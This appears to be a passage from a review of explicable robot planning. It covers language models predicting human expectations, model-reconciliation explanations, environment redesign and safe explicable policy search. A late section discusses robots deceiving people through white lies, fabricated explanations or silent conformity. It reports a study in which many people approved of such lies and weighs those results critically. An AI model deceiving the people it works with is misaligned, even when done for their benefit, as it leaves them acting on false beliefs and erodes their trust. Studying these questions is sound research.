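*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) objects to treating legible and predictable behaviour as a problem of inferring hidden mental states. It argues that people and robots work out what an action means by interacting. If so, a supervisor may have no settled expectation for the planner to estimate until the robot does something odd. Participants in the taxi study had to report a belief about traffic at every step, which may have made them think about traffic more than they otherwise would have.

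### Language models as stand-in observers

A large language model is trained on a great deal of what people have written about machines and each other, so it might predict what people expect of a robot without a new study for each one. This would require second-order theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and intend, and at the second order, the robot infers what the person believes about the robot.

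Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could tell a robot how an observer would see its plan. The robot would describe the plan in text and ask whether the observer would find it explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately obscure. They wrote 20 such situations and put the same questions to 100 people. GPT-4 did well, and by their statistical test its answers were closer to people's answers than to the correct ones.

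GPT-4 did much worse after small changes to the text. When the researchers added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer, GPT-4 got only one of the 20 situations right. Adding a label that the observer could not read also lowered its accuracy, and when the researchers repeated a question with the randomness at its maximum, its answers switched between yes and no. People did much better. Of the twenty who watched videos of one of the situations, 75% chose "can't say" when the robot was blurred out.

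Verma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's theory of mind was an illusion. Its good results on the original questions are also less relevant to planning than they appear. One question about explicability included the exact route the observer expected and the fact that the observer did not know about the blockades. GPT-4 only had to compare this route with the robot's. It did not have to predict the expected route, which is the hard part for a planner.

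Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, came closer to testing that. They gave GPT-4 short descriptions of robot behaviour, such as a robot nurse bringing a patient tea instead of coffee, and asked how surprising it was. The correlation with people's average ratings was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. But people judge some behaviour differently when a robot does it than when a human does. GPT-4 mostly gave both the same score, and its ratings of the difference had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's. This is a serious gap for explicable planning, because M_h^R describes what people expect of a robot.

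GPT-4 also had trouble when it was given videos of the robot instead of text, and described only half of them correctly. When a robot moved its arm awkwardly or took a poor route, the model's description included the robot's success but not the inefficiency. A planner that relied on GPT-4 would miss inefficient behaviour that people find inexplicable.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 found related weaknesses in models newer than GPT-4. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a robot. The models' estimates of how much people enjoyed the conversation agreed moderately to strongly with people's own ratings (correlations of 0.46 to 0.72). Their estimates of how comfortable or strange it felt correlated negatively with people's ratings (−0.44 to −0.67), so the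 models tended to pick the wrong conversations as strange.

The same reversal was complete in conversations that the researchers generated to range from happy to hostile. A reversal that complete could also come from how the question was worded or scored. However, when four members of the lab talked to a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5, they rated the strangeness 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the model estimated 1.25. This gap suggests that the model does tend to underestimate strangeness, though the sample was very small and the ratings were of conversations, not plans.

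Interpreting people's behaviour also remains difficult. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a model that processes images and text accurately described how people behaved around a robot in 65 of 108 video clips. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) found that chat models often fail to meet users' criteria for judging their answers, even when the answers seem reasonable.

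According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models match people on standard tests of theory of mind, but the link between the beliefs they represent and the actions they plan is still brittle. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) covers work that traces many errors to a poor grasp of the situation rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A language model could therefore correctly represent that the supervisor has an outdated map and still be wrong about which route the supervisor expects, because it misrepresents the building.

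If so, the language model could supply the beliefs and a planner could find the routes. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) divides the work similarly for a different problem, inferring what a person is trying to build. The language model predicts what the person would do for each possible goal and compares this with what they did. A Bayesian update then turns the comparison into probabilities. For explicable planning, the language model might list the mistaken beliefs people could have about a robot and how common each one is. The planner would use these as its candidates and starting probabilities.

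None of these studies compared people with a recent language model on the same robot plans, so a designer would have to check the model's estimates against real observers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers validate simulated participants. One of the stricter checks has the model predict the results of unpublished studies, which it can't have seen in training. Matching people's ratings on average would still not be enough for a robot that works with one person, because a single predicted rating leaves out the disagreement among people that a set of candidate models is meant to preserve.

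### Expectations as evidence of what people want

People choose goals and instructions based on their beliefs about the robot, so their expectations can also reveal what they want. *Goal Alignment* (2023) applies this to goals. A person who assigns a goal expects the robot to follow a certain plan, and that plan can reflect wishes that the stated goal leaves out.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to reward functions, which give the robot points for what it does. In one example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed up the switches and writes a reward function that they expect to lead to the safe state. The robot knows what the switches do, but it maximises the reward and ends up in the unsafe state. The supervisor would not accept any better reward function, because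 any reward that sends the robot to the safe state looks wrong in the supervisor's model.

In this case, the action the supervisor expects from the robot conflicts with the outcome they expect. A robot that simply copied the expected action would press the dangerous switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan want the robot to meet the supervisor's expectations about the outcome, by reaching the safe state and avoiding the unsafe one, even if its action is unexpected.

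The robot has to infer these expectations, because people do not list them all. For example, someone may not want a robot on the table but never say so, because they think it can't jump. The method infers expectations from the reward function and the person's model. It assumes that the person checked, in their own model, that every optimal way to earn the reward was acceptable. A state that the robot would visit in at least one of these ways can't be forbidden, and a state that it could skip in at least one of them can't be required. The robot then looks for behaviour in its own model that respects all the prohibitions and requirements that remain possible. If it finds none, it asks the person about particular states.

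On simulated grids with up to 144 squares, the robot asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the task, and met every expectation. A version of an earlier method that could not ask questions violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. No people took part, and a program answered every question correctly. The method needs an accurate model of what the person believes. If that model wrongly includes an optimal route through a forbidden square, the robot treats the square as acceptable and may drive through it without asking.

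## Explaining the plan or changing the workplace instead

Instead of changing its plan to match what a person expects, a robot can keep the plan and correct the person's model of it, or its owner can change the workplace so that the lowest-cost plan is also the expected one. For the robot that has to darken a room, driving to the switch and pressing it costs 9 and breaking the bulb costs 3, so conforming adds a cost of 6 every evening. The robot could instead tell the person that it has a damaged wheel, which raises the cost of driving. Or the owner could fit a second switch under the lamp, where the robot already stands, so that pressing it is the lowest-cost plan in both the robot's model and the person's. Conforming is the best choice only if messages and switches have a high cost, or if the robot will rarely do the job.

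### The smallest explanation that is enough

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model. They break a model into single statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm" or "the block starts at location 1", and each correction adds or removes one statement. The corrections have to agree with the robot's own model. An explanation E is complete if the robot's plan π is optimal in the corrected model:

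C(π, M_h^R + E) = C*(M_h^R + E),

where C* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. It is not enough to show that the plan works, because the person might still believe that a better one exists.

A robot may need to say little to explain its plan. For example, the Fetch robot's plan for carrying a block includes tucking in its arm before it drives. The person doesn't know three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and the tucking action also lowers the torso.

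| What the robot tells the person | Corrections | Is the plan now optimal for the person? | Could a later correction undo this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | 2 | Yes | No |
| All three facts | 3 | Yes | No |

The single correction is the smallest complete explanation. But if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the robot's plan will seem wrong again. They don't know that tucking also lowers the torso, so they expect a separate step for it. The explanation with two corrections avoids this problem, so it suits a robot that will work with the same person for a long time.

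To find the smallest complete explanation, a program starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. A planner checks whether the robot's plan is optimal in each corrected model. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible sets of corrections, and the search took almost two hours on one block-stacking problem, compared with 18 seconds for three differences. The listener needed only one or two of ten corrections in the rover problems, but four or five out of five in the logistics problems.

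The method assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot and will work out without help that the plan is now the best one. It also treats all corrections as equally useful. Several explanations can tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people do not value them equally.

An explanation of this kind makes the plan less surprising, but the person may still object to it. Once they know about the damaged wheel, breaking the bulb is the optimal plan in their model too, but they still have to buy a new bulb.

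### Balancing corrections against detours

The robot can also explain part of the difference and conform to the rest. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, search for a plan and an explanation together. The plan has to work in M^R and be optimal in the person's corrected model. Among the pairs that meet these conditions, the robot chooses the one with the lowest value of

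|E| + w · [C(π) − C*],

where |E| is the number of corrections and the bracket is the extra cost of the plan in the robot's own model. The researchers call the weight α, but a high value favours the robot's own optimal plan, which is the opposite of the trade-off weight α in explicable planning.

If w is 0, extra plan cost does not matter and the robot picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections, though that plan may still need some. In a search-and-reconnaissance example, the commander expects the robot to take a route that rubble has blocked. The robot can clear another passage and report one blocked path, or take its optimal route and report three changes to the map. Planners that only conform to the commander's expectations cannot handle this case, because no workable plan matches them.

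At the other extreme, the robot always uses an optimal plan. Setting w to the total number of differences between the models guarantees this if any worse plan costs at least one unit more. The robot then picks an optimal plan that is easy to explain. A later version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, points out that the explanation for this plan can be shorter than the shortest one for a plan chosen in advance.

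The researchers tried the three kinds of plan on maps of a damaged building. The first three columns below give their averages, and the last gives the result of the formula.

| Plan | Corrections | Cost to the robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3w |
| Explicable plan | 0 | 16 | 10.5w |

The robot conforms fully if w is below about 0.13, uses the balanced plan up to 0.5, and explains everything if w is higher. The first correction reduces plan cost by 7.5 units, and each remaining one reduces it by 2. So conforming fully is the best choice only if avoiding a single correction is worth more than 7.5 units, which is more than the entire cost of the optimal plan. These thresholds are rough because the averages do not all come from the same maps, but conforming almost tripled the plan cost on these maps.

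### What people did with the explanations

The researchers had 27 participants each play the commander in a game with 12 maps. The robot showed a route, and the participant had to say whether it was optimal or merely workable. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could give up 5 points for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. The researchers also told them they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible.

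Participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable than when it was balanced or optimal. The rates for balanced and optimal plans were similar, since both look wrong until the robot explains them. A balanced plan needs a shorter explanation than an optimal one, but people are about as likely to ask for it.

Even with explicable plans, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring and partly to the effort of checking a route. The scoring alone could explain much of it, because a wrong answer left a participant 70 points worse off than a right one. An explanation deducted only 5 points, so it was worth requesting if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points. The counts behind the comparison are also puzzling, since 27 people and 12 maps should give 324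 plans, but the paper lists 447 instances.

Some participants asked for explanations often and others rarely, with few in between. This suggests the weight should be set for each person, and the researchers propose learning it from that person's requests.

A separate paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tests whether people would explain plans this way themselves. Participants took the robot's position and explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 people who only had to show that each route worked and was optimal mostly marked every difference. The 10 who were also told to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. People can evidently find such explanations, but they did not prefer them unless asked to be brief.

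Participants generally agreed that the corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient. Many added notes of their own, and some compared the cost of the route with that of the alternatives. The corrections do not include this comparison, so the listener has to make it.

The paper's other experiment is the game with 27 players, so it is not independent evidence. Players who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the route correctly. However, the correct answer after a complete explanation was always "optimal", so a player who took any explanation as a recommendation would have got it right. Players who received incomplete explanations, which proved only that the route worked, usually judged it correctly too, and this is better evidence that people were reasoning about the map.

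### When an action does the explaining

Some people who wrote explanations left out facts that a teammate would discover by watching. For example, if a commander sees a robot drive through a corridor that the commander believed was blocked, nobody has to explain that the corridor is open.

In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) build explanation into the plan, so the robot explains its plan while carrying it out. Their planner treats each message as an action with its own cost, alongside actions such as moving and opening doors. Every action has to be possible in M^R and also seem possible to the person, as in the merged planning problem that Kulkarni and colleagues later derived from this work. The planner also tracks which of the robot's rules the person knows. A message changes what the person knows, and an ordinary action can too.

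In one example, a commander is wrong about three places in a building. The last corridor on the expected route is blocked, a passage the commander thinks is on fire is clear, and a door the commander thinks is locked is unlocked. A normal move costs 10, opening the door costs 10 and going through it costs 20.

| Route | Cost of the route | Messages needed | Total if a message costs 1 | Total if a message costs 100 |
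|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the clear passage | 80 | 2 | 82 | 280 |
| Through the door | 100 | 1 | 101 | 200 |

(The total for the second route includes one move that the printed plan skips.) Both routes require a message about the blocked corridor, because otherwise the commander would wonder why the robot did not go that way. The route through the passage also requires a message that there is no fire, but the route through the door needs no second message because the commander sees the door open and realises that it was unlocked. Using the door adds 20 units of travel and saves one message, so it is the better choice when a message counts as more than 20 units.

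An action can inform only people who are watching, and only once it happens. Until the door opens, the commander sees a robot heading for a door they believe is locked, and may intervene. The designer also has to specify what people will infer from each action, or use a simple rule to determine it.

Planning with messages as actions is also faster than searching through models. On 75 problems from five standard domains, the new method solved 39 within the time limit, compared with 22 for the earlier search. Most of the difference came from one domain about lifts, where the new method solved 15 problems and the earlier search solved 1.

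### Changing the workplace

Every new person needs the message, and a detour takes the robot extra effort every time, but a change to the workplace costs money only once. If the change costs K and saves c on each task, it breaks even after K/c tasks. Suppose the second switch under the lamp costs 60, in the same units as the robot's effort, and pressing it takes 1. A conforming robot would otherwise spend 9 every evening, so the switch saves 8 each time and breaks even by the eighth evening.

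The calculation is more complicated when the robot cannot do what people expect, and changing the workplace removes their surprise but not the robot's detour. In their 2020 paper on designing environments, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between the tables, but it can't, so it takes a roundabout route. The owner could put up two barriers to show that the gap is closed. The robot would still take the same route, but customers would now expect it.

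Kulkarni and colleagues assume that surprise fades. Each time the robot repeats a task, there is some probability that the person no longer cares about the odd behaviour. If S is the surprise on the first occasion and γ the factor by which it shrinks each time, the total over T tasks is

S + γS + γ²S + … = S · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

The best design minimises a weighted sum of this total, the cost of the changes, and the robot's plan cost over all T tasks. For the restaurant, γ is 0.9 and the cost of the changes has a weight of 30, so two barriers add 60 to the sum if each costs 1. Surprise is the exponential of the extra plan cost in the person's model.

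The number of visits needed to justify the barriers depends heavily on the length of the detour. If the robot's route is two moves longer than customers expect, the barriers reduce the score from e² to 1, saving 6.4 on the first visit. The total savings reach 60, enough to justify the barriers, on the 27th visit. If the route is four moves longer, the barriers save 53.6 on the first visit and the total passes 60 on the second. In the paper's run, the program chose no barriers for a single visit and both barriers for ten, which fits a four-move detour better than a two-move one.

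Fading surprise also limits the total savings. With γ at 0.9, they can never exceed ten times the first saving, so a change that costs more than this will never break even. But a restaurant also gets new customers, who are not used to the robot. If every customer were new, the barriers would break even after 10 visits instead of 27, even with the shorter detour. No people took part in the study, and the rate at which surprise fades is an assumption. If repeated odd behavior instead convinces people that the robot is broken, changing the workplace would break even sooner.

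Some changes make the robot's work harder. In a simulated delivery task, people believed that the robot could load a truck wherever the driver was. The proposed change required the driver to get out before loading or unloading, which reduced surprise but added steps to the plan. By the paper's average figures for a single task, the change reduces the penalty for surprise by 0.66, but adds a one-time penalty of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.18 per task for the longer plan. It is worthwhile from the first task, but the reduction shrinks with each repetition while the penalty for the extra steps stays the same, so by about the 36th task the total added penalty exceeds the total reduction. In the researchers' test on one delivery problem, the program likewise chose changes for short periods but none for 50 tasks.

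Kulkarni and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem, in which a robot locked in a cage behaves exactly as expected and gets nothing done. They recommend redesign for structured places with repetitive work, such as warehouses. A search-and-rescue team, by contrast, cannot put up barriers in a collapsed building before it sends in the robot.

Redesigning the workplace can also overlap with explaining the plan. The researchers say that in the paper's three standard test domains, a change may in practice mean notifying people of a new rule, for example that the robot can't move diagonally in certain places. Such a notice corrects M_h^R once for everyone. A sign on the wall can make the same correction as a message, and it takes less effort if many people pass it.

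### Does a conforming robot deceive people?

Barriers and explanations bring people's beliefs closer to the truth. A robot that simply does what people expect can leave a false belief in place, as the taxi did when its explicable schedule led people to conclude that traffic was light. If the rescue robot clears the rubble from the expected route without telling the commander, the commander has no reason to doubt the rest of the map and may send a medical team into another blocked corridor.

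Some people object to this even when no harm follows. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts white lies by AI systems as deception because people would want to know whether a statement is true, even if a false one would benefit them. It adds that the system could usually provide the same benefit honestly. A conforming robot makes no statement, so the argument does not apply directly. It applies much more strongly if the commander asks whether this is the robot's best route and the robot says yes.

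Explaining the true plan takes time and attention, which may be scarce in a rescue. How much it takes depends on what the robot chooses to say. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022), the robot first mentions the actions that most increase the probability of its true plan and goal in the person's model. In the study, 10 people read descriptions of a warehouse robot's plan, one action at a time, and guessed its goal. After 20% of the plan, or about two actions, 85% of their guesses were right. To reach the same accuracy, they needed half the plan when they read the actions from last to first, and almost all of it when they read them in order.

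The study was small. It also dealt with an unknown goal rather than a mistaken belief about the robot, so two sentences may not be enough to correct a map. But it suggests that researchers who assume explanations are long may be thinking of badly chosen ones.

The other reply is that explanations can also mislead. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their book that the smallest explanation could count as a lie by omission, because it may rely on the person's other false beliefs to stay short. The person who knows only that the Fetch has to tuck in its arm might raise the torso again before driving and tip the robot over.

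A planner could go further and invent facts. The designer chooses whether to require every correction to agree with M^R, and without that rule a false explanation may be shorter than any true one. Kambhampati gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 people what they thought of lies told to explain a plan. Participants imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake, one of whom wants to know why the other is taking such a winding route. The true explanation is rubble in several places, and the route makes sense only if all of them are mentioned. A false claim that a certain door is blocked would satisfy the teammate at once. In one group both teammates were human, in another a robot gave the explanation to a human, and in the third a human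 gave it to a robot.

Opinions were divided, with most people clearly for or against. More people supported the white lie than opposed it, and about 60% approved when a human told it to a robot. This approval disappeared when participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, except for lies told to robots. Across all the scenarios, which included other kinds of manipulation, people judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so.

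The study is weak support for letting robots lie. Participants rated statements that began "It is fine to provide this untrue information" and then gave a reason to agree, which may have encouraged approval. The scenario was also imaginary. A lie that people accept only if nobody discovers it is a poor basis for a team that reviews its missions afterwards. The study did not cover conforming, so it can't show whether people would mind a robot that takes the expected route and says nothing.

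People were much more comfortable with a true explanation that the robot had not used in its planning than with a white lie. One such explanation was that the left and right blocks of the building have no connection in the upper part of the map. Only 15% objected when one human explained a plan to another this way, and support was higher in the groups with a robot. For a busy commander, a true summary at the right level of detail may serve the same purpose as the white lie.

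Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare these lies with those that doctors have told patients for the patients' own good. An earlier version of their paper, *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), cites the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of "cumulative harm". A placebo works because patients trust their doctor, and each one they discover makes the next less effective. A robot that conforms to keep people's trust similarly risks losing it if they later discover that it knew a better route.

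The formulas for balancing explanations and detours omit this risk. They include the robot's costs and the number of corrections, but a true belief has value in them only if it makes the current plan look right. A designer could add a penalty for each false belief that someone is likely to act on. The robot would then tell the commander about a blocked corridor that the medical team needed, even if it did not affect the robot's own route. Other corrections could wait until the commander had time to read them.

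## Explicable behaviour in learned policies, and how to keep it safe

The robot in the rescue mission can explain its route in advance because it knows which action it will take at every step. A robot on ice can't predict its actions this way because it might slip. If it slips on one move in ten, it completes a four-move plan as intended only 66% of the time. It therefore needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might reach.

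### From plans to policies

Plan distances compare one sequence of actions with another, so they don't suit a policy that can produce a different sequence on every trip. The person watching doesn't expect a single sequence either. They may think the robot will probably drive straight across the ice but might slide and correct its course.

Continuous actions cause another problem. Driving at 50 km/h and driving at 50.1 km/h are different actions, so two trips along the same road may have no action in common. The action distance between the trips would then be 1, the maximum, even though nobody watching could tell them apart.

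Researchers usually describe tasks with uncertain outcomes as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function r
- a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The next state depends only on the current state and action. The return of a trip is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 100 at the third step adds 81. The value of a policy π in state s, written V^π(s), is the average return from that state onwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Costs become negative rewards, so the robot maximises return instead of minimising cost.

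If the robot doesn't know T, it can use reinforcement learning. It tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and gradually shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher returns.

M_h^R becomes a second MDP with the same states and actions. The person may be wrong about the transition function, for instance about how well the robot grips ice, and may also reward different things.

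### Learning which behaviour people expect

*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) extends explicable planning to MDPs that the robot has to learn. In its example, a drone flies to a destination in a strong wind that the observer doesn't know about. The observer expects the almost straight flight the drone would make on a calm day. The drone's best route in the wind is a smooth curve, but a zigzag looks more like what the observer expects.

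The robot maximises its average return in M^R plus λ · E(π), where E is an explicability score and λ does the same job as the trade-off weight α. The score compares two sets of probabilities. For each trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of states and actions, p(τ) is the probability that the robot's policy produces it, and p_h(τ) is the probability that the person assigns to it. Then

E(π) = −Σ p(τ) · log[ p(τ) / p_h(τ) ].

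This is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the drone has only two routes, and the observer gives the straight one a probability of 0.9 and the curved one 0.1.

| What the drone does | Score |
|---|---|
| Flies straight nine times in ten | 0 |
| Always flies straight | −0.11 |
| Flies straight half the time | −0.51 |
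| Always flies the curve | −2.30 |

A drone scores highest when it matches the observer's probabilities exactly. Gong and Zhang intend this, since they want a trajectory to lose points if it appears more or less often than the observer expects. But to someone who watches a single flight, the drone that always flies straight is surely the least surprising.

The robot can't calculate the score directly, because p_h exists only in the observer's head. In the person's model, the probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps. Each step contributes the probability that the robot chooses this action and the probability that the action leads to this state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which each step adds

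u = log T_h(s′ | s, a) + log π_h(a | s),

where T_h is the person's transition function and π_h the policy they expect. If the person gives the action a probability of 0.8 and its outcome 0.5, the step adds −0.92.

The robot doesn't have to learn T_h and π_h separately, because only their sum matters. Gong and Zhang call this sum a surrogate reward, u. To learn it, they show people two short segments of behaviour and ask which is more expected. If the values of u over the steps of one segment add up to −1 and those of the other to −3, the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Training adjusts u until the predictions fit people's answers. Gong and Zhang prove that exactly one function u reproduces the expected probabilities, but finding it could require comparing every pair of trajectories. In practice, they rescale the values that training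 produces.

With u in place, the robot maximises the following sum at each step:

r + λ · [ u + entropy of the next state + entropy of the action ].

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. The term for the next state steers the robot towards places where outcomes are more random. Gong and Zhang reason that the choice of action matters less there, so the robot's trajectory may match the expected one even if its policy doesn't. This seems an odd thing to reward in a robot that works near people. If the observer is right about the outcomes, u contains an equally large penalty for randomness, and the two cancel. But rescaling u can stop them from cancelling fully, so the robot could still be steered towards unpredictable places.

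The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The robot acts on its current policy and stores what happens.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the next state.
3. The program picks pairs of segments about which its estimate of u is uncertain, and people say which segment they expected more.
4. It updates u to fit their answers.
5. Once it has enough data, it improves the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning, using the combined reward.

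An earlier version of the work, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases* (2021), puts more emphasis on the risk in step 3. People's biases can skew their feedback and lead a learning robot away from its designer's purpose, which is why the designer's reward r stays in the sum.

### Tests on ice and sand

Gong and Zhang first used four small maps and simulated observers. The robot gained 100 points at the goal, lost 100 in a pit and lost 1 at every step. On maps 1 and 2, the observer wrongly believed that the robot was more likely to fall into the pit when it passed close by. On maps 3 and 4, the observer expected the robot to slip on an icy road and cope easily with a sandy one. The robot actually handled ice well, but it got stuck in sand on map 3 and was slowed down by it on map 4.

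The new method took a detour around the pit on maps 1 and 2, where soft actor-critic alone took the shortest path. On map 3 it chose the ice, against the observer's expectation, and on map 4 it chose the sand. Its behaviour matched the observer's expectations when this took a little extra effort, but not when it would have left the robot stranded.

Two other methods did worse. One learned only from the observer's feedback. The other, policy shaping, learned one policy from the designer's reward and another from the feedback, and multiplied their action probabilities. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the products are equal and the robot has no reason to prefer either action. On map 3, policy shaping got stuck and averaged a return of −179.

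The paper lists explicability scores of 92 to 95 for the new method, close to its returns, but the formula cannot give a score above 0. The listed figures look like the sum of the return and the explicability score. If so, subtracting the return gives the scores in the last three columns.

| Map | Return, new method | Return, soft actor-critic | Score, new method | Score, soft actor-critic | Score, feedback only |
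|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 97.5 | −0.7 | −4.9 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 94.1 | 95.7 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −2.3 |
| 3 | 96.8 | 94.5 | −2.1 | −2.6 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −0.03 |

On this reading, the new method is more explicable than soft actor-critic on every map and loses at most two points of return. But learning from feedback alone comes closer to what the observer expects on maps 3 and 4, so the new method is not the most explicable on all four, contrary to Gong and Zhang's conclusion. Learning from feedback alone would be expected to do well on this measure because it ignores everything else, but its returns on those two maps were only −51 and 27.

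Gong and Zhang tuned the weight λ by hand for each map, with values between 2.0 and 2.8. Their tests therefore don't show that a designer could choose one weight in advance and get sensible behaviour on a new map.

### A car on a sleety road

The study with people used a simulated motorway, where an autonomous car follows another car that suddenly slows down. Braking is enough on a dry road, but the brakes work poorly on a sleety one, so the best response there is to steer into the next lane.

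Fifteen people recruited online took part in the training stage, and one failed an attention check. They rated how important various aspects of driving were, and the researchers turned these ratings into the car's reward function. Distance to the car in front received the highest rating, 4.57 out of 5. The participants then learned that the road was sleety and chose the behaviour that best matched their expectations. Twelve of the 14 expected the car to slow down effectively when it braked. Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely familiar events are.

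A new group, with 11 valid responses, watched three policies on the sleety road and rated each from 1 to 10.

| Learned from | What the car does | Return | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward only | Steers away at once | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| Feedback only | Brakes and stays in its lane | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Both | Brakes, then steers away | 11.0 | 7.6 |

The three ratings differed significantly (p = 0.037), but the evidence that combining both sources beats feedback alone is weak, because the gap between 7.6 and 5.9 is smaller than the standard deviation of either rating and the paper doesn't test it separately. It's also unclear whether people gave high ratings to behaviour they expected or to behaviour they liked.

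The participants rated the car that only braked slightly higher than the car that steered away at once, although the braking car came dangerously close to the one in front. They seem to have misjudged the brakes even though they knew about the sleet. A car that learned only from people like them would learn to drive in a way that looks right to them but causes collisions.

### The box beside the cup

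Gong and Zhang rely on the designer's reward to keep the robot safe, and λ sets how far the robot may depart from it. Nothing in the sum limits how much of that reward the robot can lose. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) illustrates the danger with a robot arm that hands a box to a person. The robot can put the box at A, which is close to the person but near a cup, or at B, which is further away. If the cup is empty, the robot should use A, because knocking the cup over hardly matters. If the cup is full, the spilled water could cause an electric shock, but the person may not be able to tell that it is full and so expects A either way.

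An invented example shows what goes wrong with a single weight. A completed handover earns 100 points. The effort of putting the box at A takes off 2 points, and at B it takes off 4. The robot can also move the cup out of the way and then use A, which takes off 10. If the cup is full, putting the box at A has a 5% chance of causing a spill, which takes off 400 points, or 20 on average. The person believes the cup is empty and wants the box within reach.

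| Policy with a full cup | Return in M^R | Return in M_h^R |
|---|---|---|
| Put the box at A | 78 | 98 |
| Move the cup, then use A | 90 | 90 |
| Put the box at B | 96 | 70 |

Suppose the robot maximises its own return plus w times the return in the person's model. It chooses B if w is below 0.3, moves the cup if w is between 0.3 and 1.5, and risks the spill if w is higher. A designer might settle on w = 1 after watching the robot move the cup. But the right weight depends on the units of the returns, as it does with α. If another expert writes M_h^R with every reward doubled, w = 1 has the effect that w = 2 had before, and the robot risks the spill by putting the box beside the full cup.

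### A limit on what the robot may give up

Hanni and colleagues replace the weight with a limit. The designer chooses a number δ, above 0 and at most 1, and the robot may use a policy π only if

V^π(s) ≥ δ · V*(s) in every state s,

where both values come from M^R and V* is the value of an optimal policy. Among the policies that pass, the robot looks for the highest return in M_h^R, which serves as the explicability score. Rescaling the person's model no longer matters, because the bound doesn't use it.

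The best return with a full cup is 96, so different values of δ have these effects:

| δ | Lowest return allowed | Policies that pass | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 91.2 | B | B |
| 0.90 | 86.4 | B; moving the cup | Moves the cup, then uses A |
| 0.80 | 76.8 | All three | A |

At 0.90, the robot finds a compromise that gives the person the box where they expect it. At 0.80, it takes the 5% risk of a spill, and this policy counts as safe under the paper's definition.

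The bound has to hold in every state because a policy could meet it on average and still be dangerous in a rare state. Suppose the cup is full on only one morning in twenty. A robot that always uses A then has an average return of 97, well above 90% of the best possible average. But on a morning when the cup is full, its return is 78, which fails the test. The robot can still use A whenever the cup is empty, since a policy may choose different actions in different states.

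However, a percentage of the return is an awkward way to express safety. If the designer awarded 1,000 points for a handover instead of 100, every policy would gain 900 points and their order would stay the same. The returns would be 978, 990 and 996, and the limit at δ = 0.90 would be 896.4, so putting the box beside the full cup would pass. The formula also fails when returns are negative. If the best possible return in some state is −10, the limit at δ = 0.90 is −9, which no policy can meet.

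### Searching for policies within the bound

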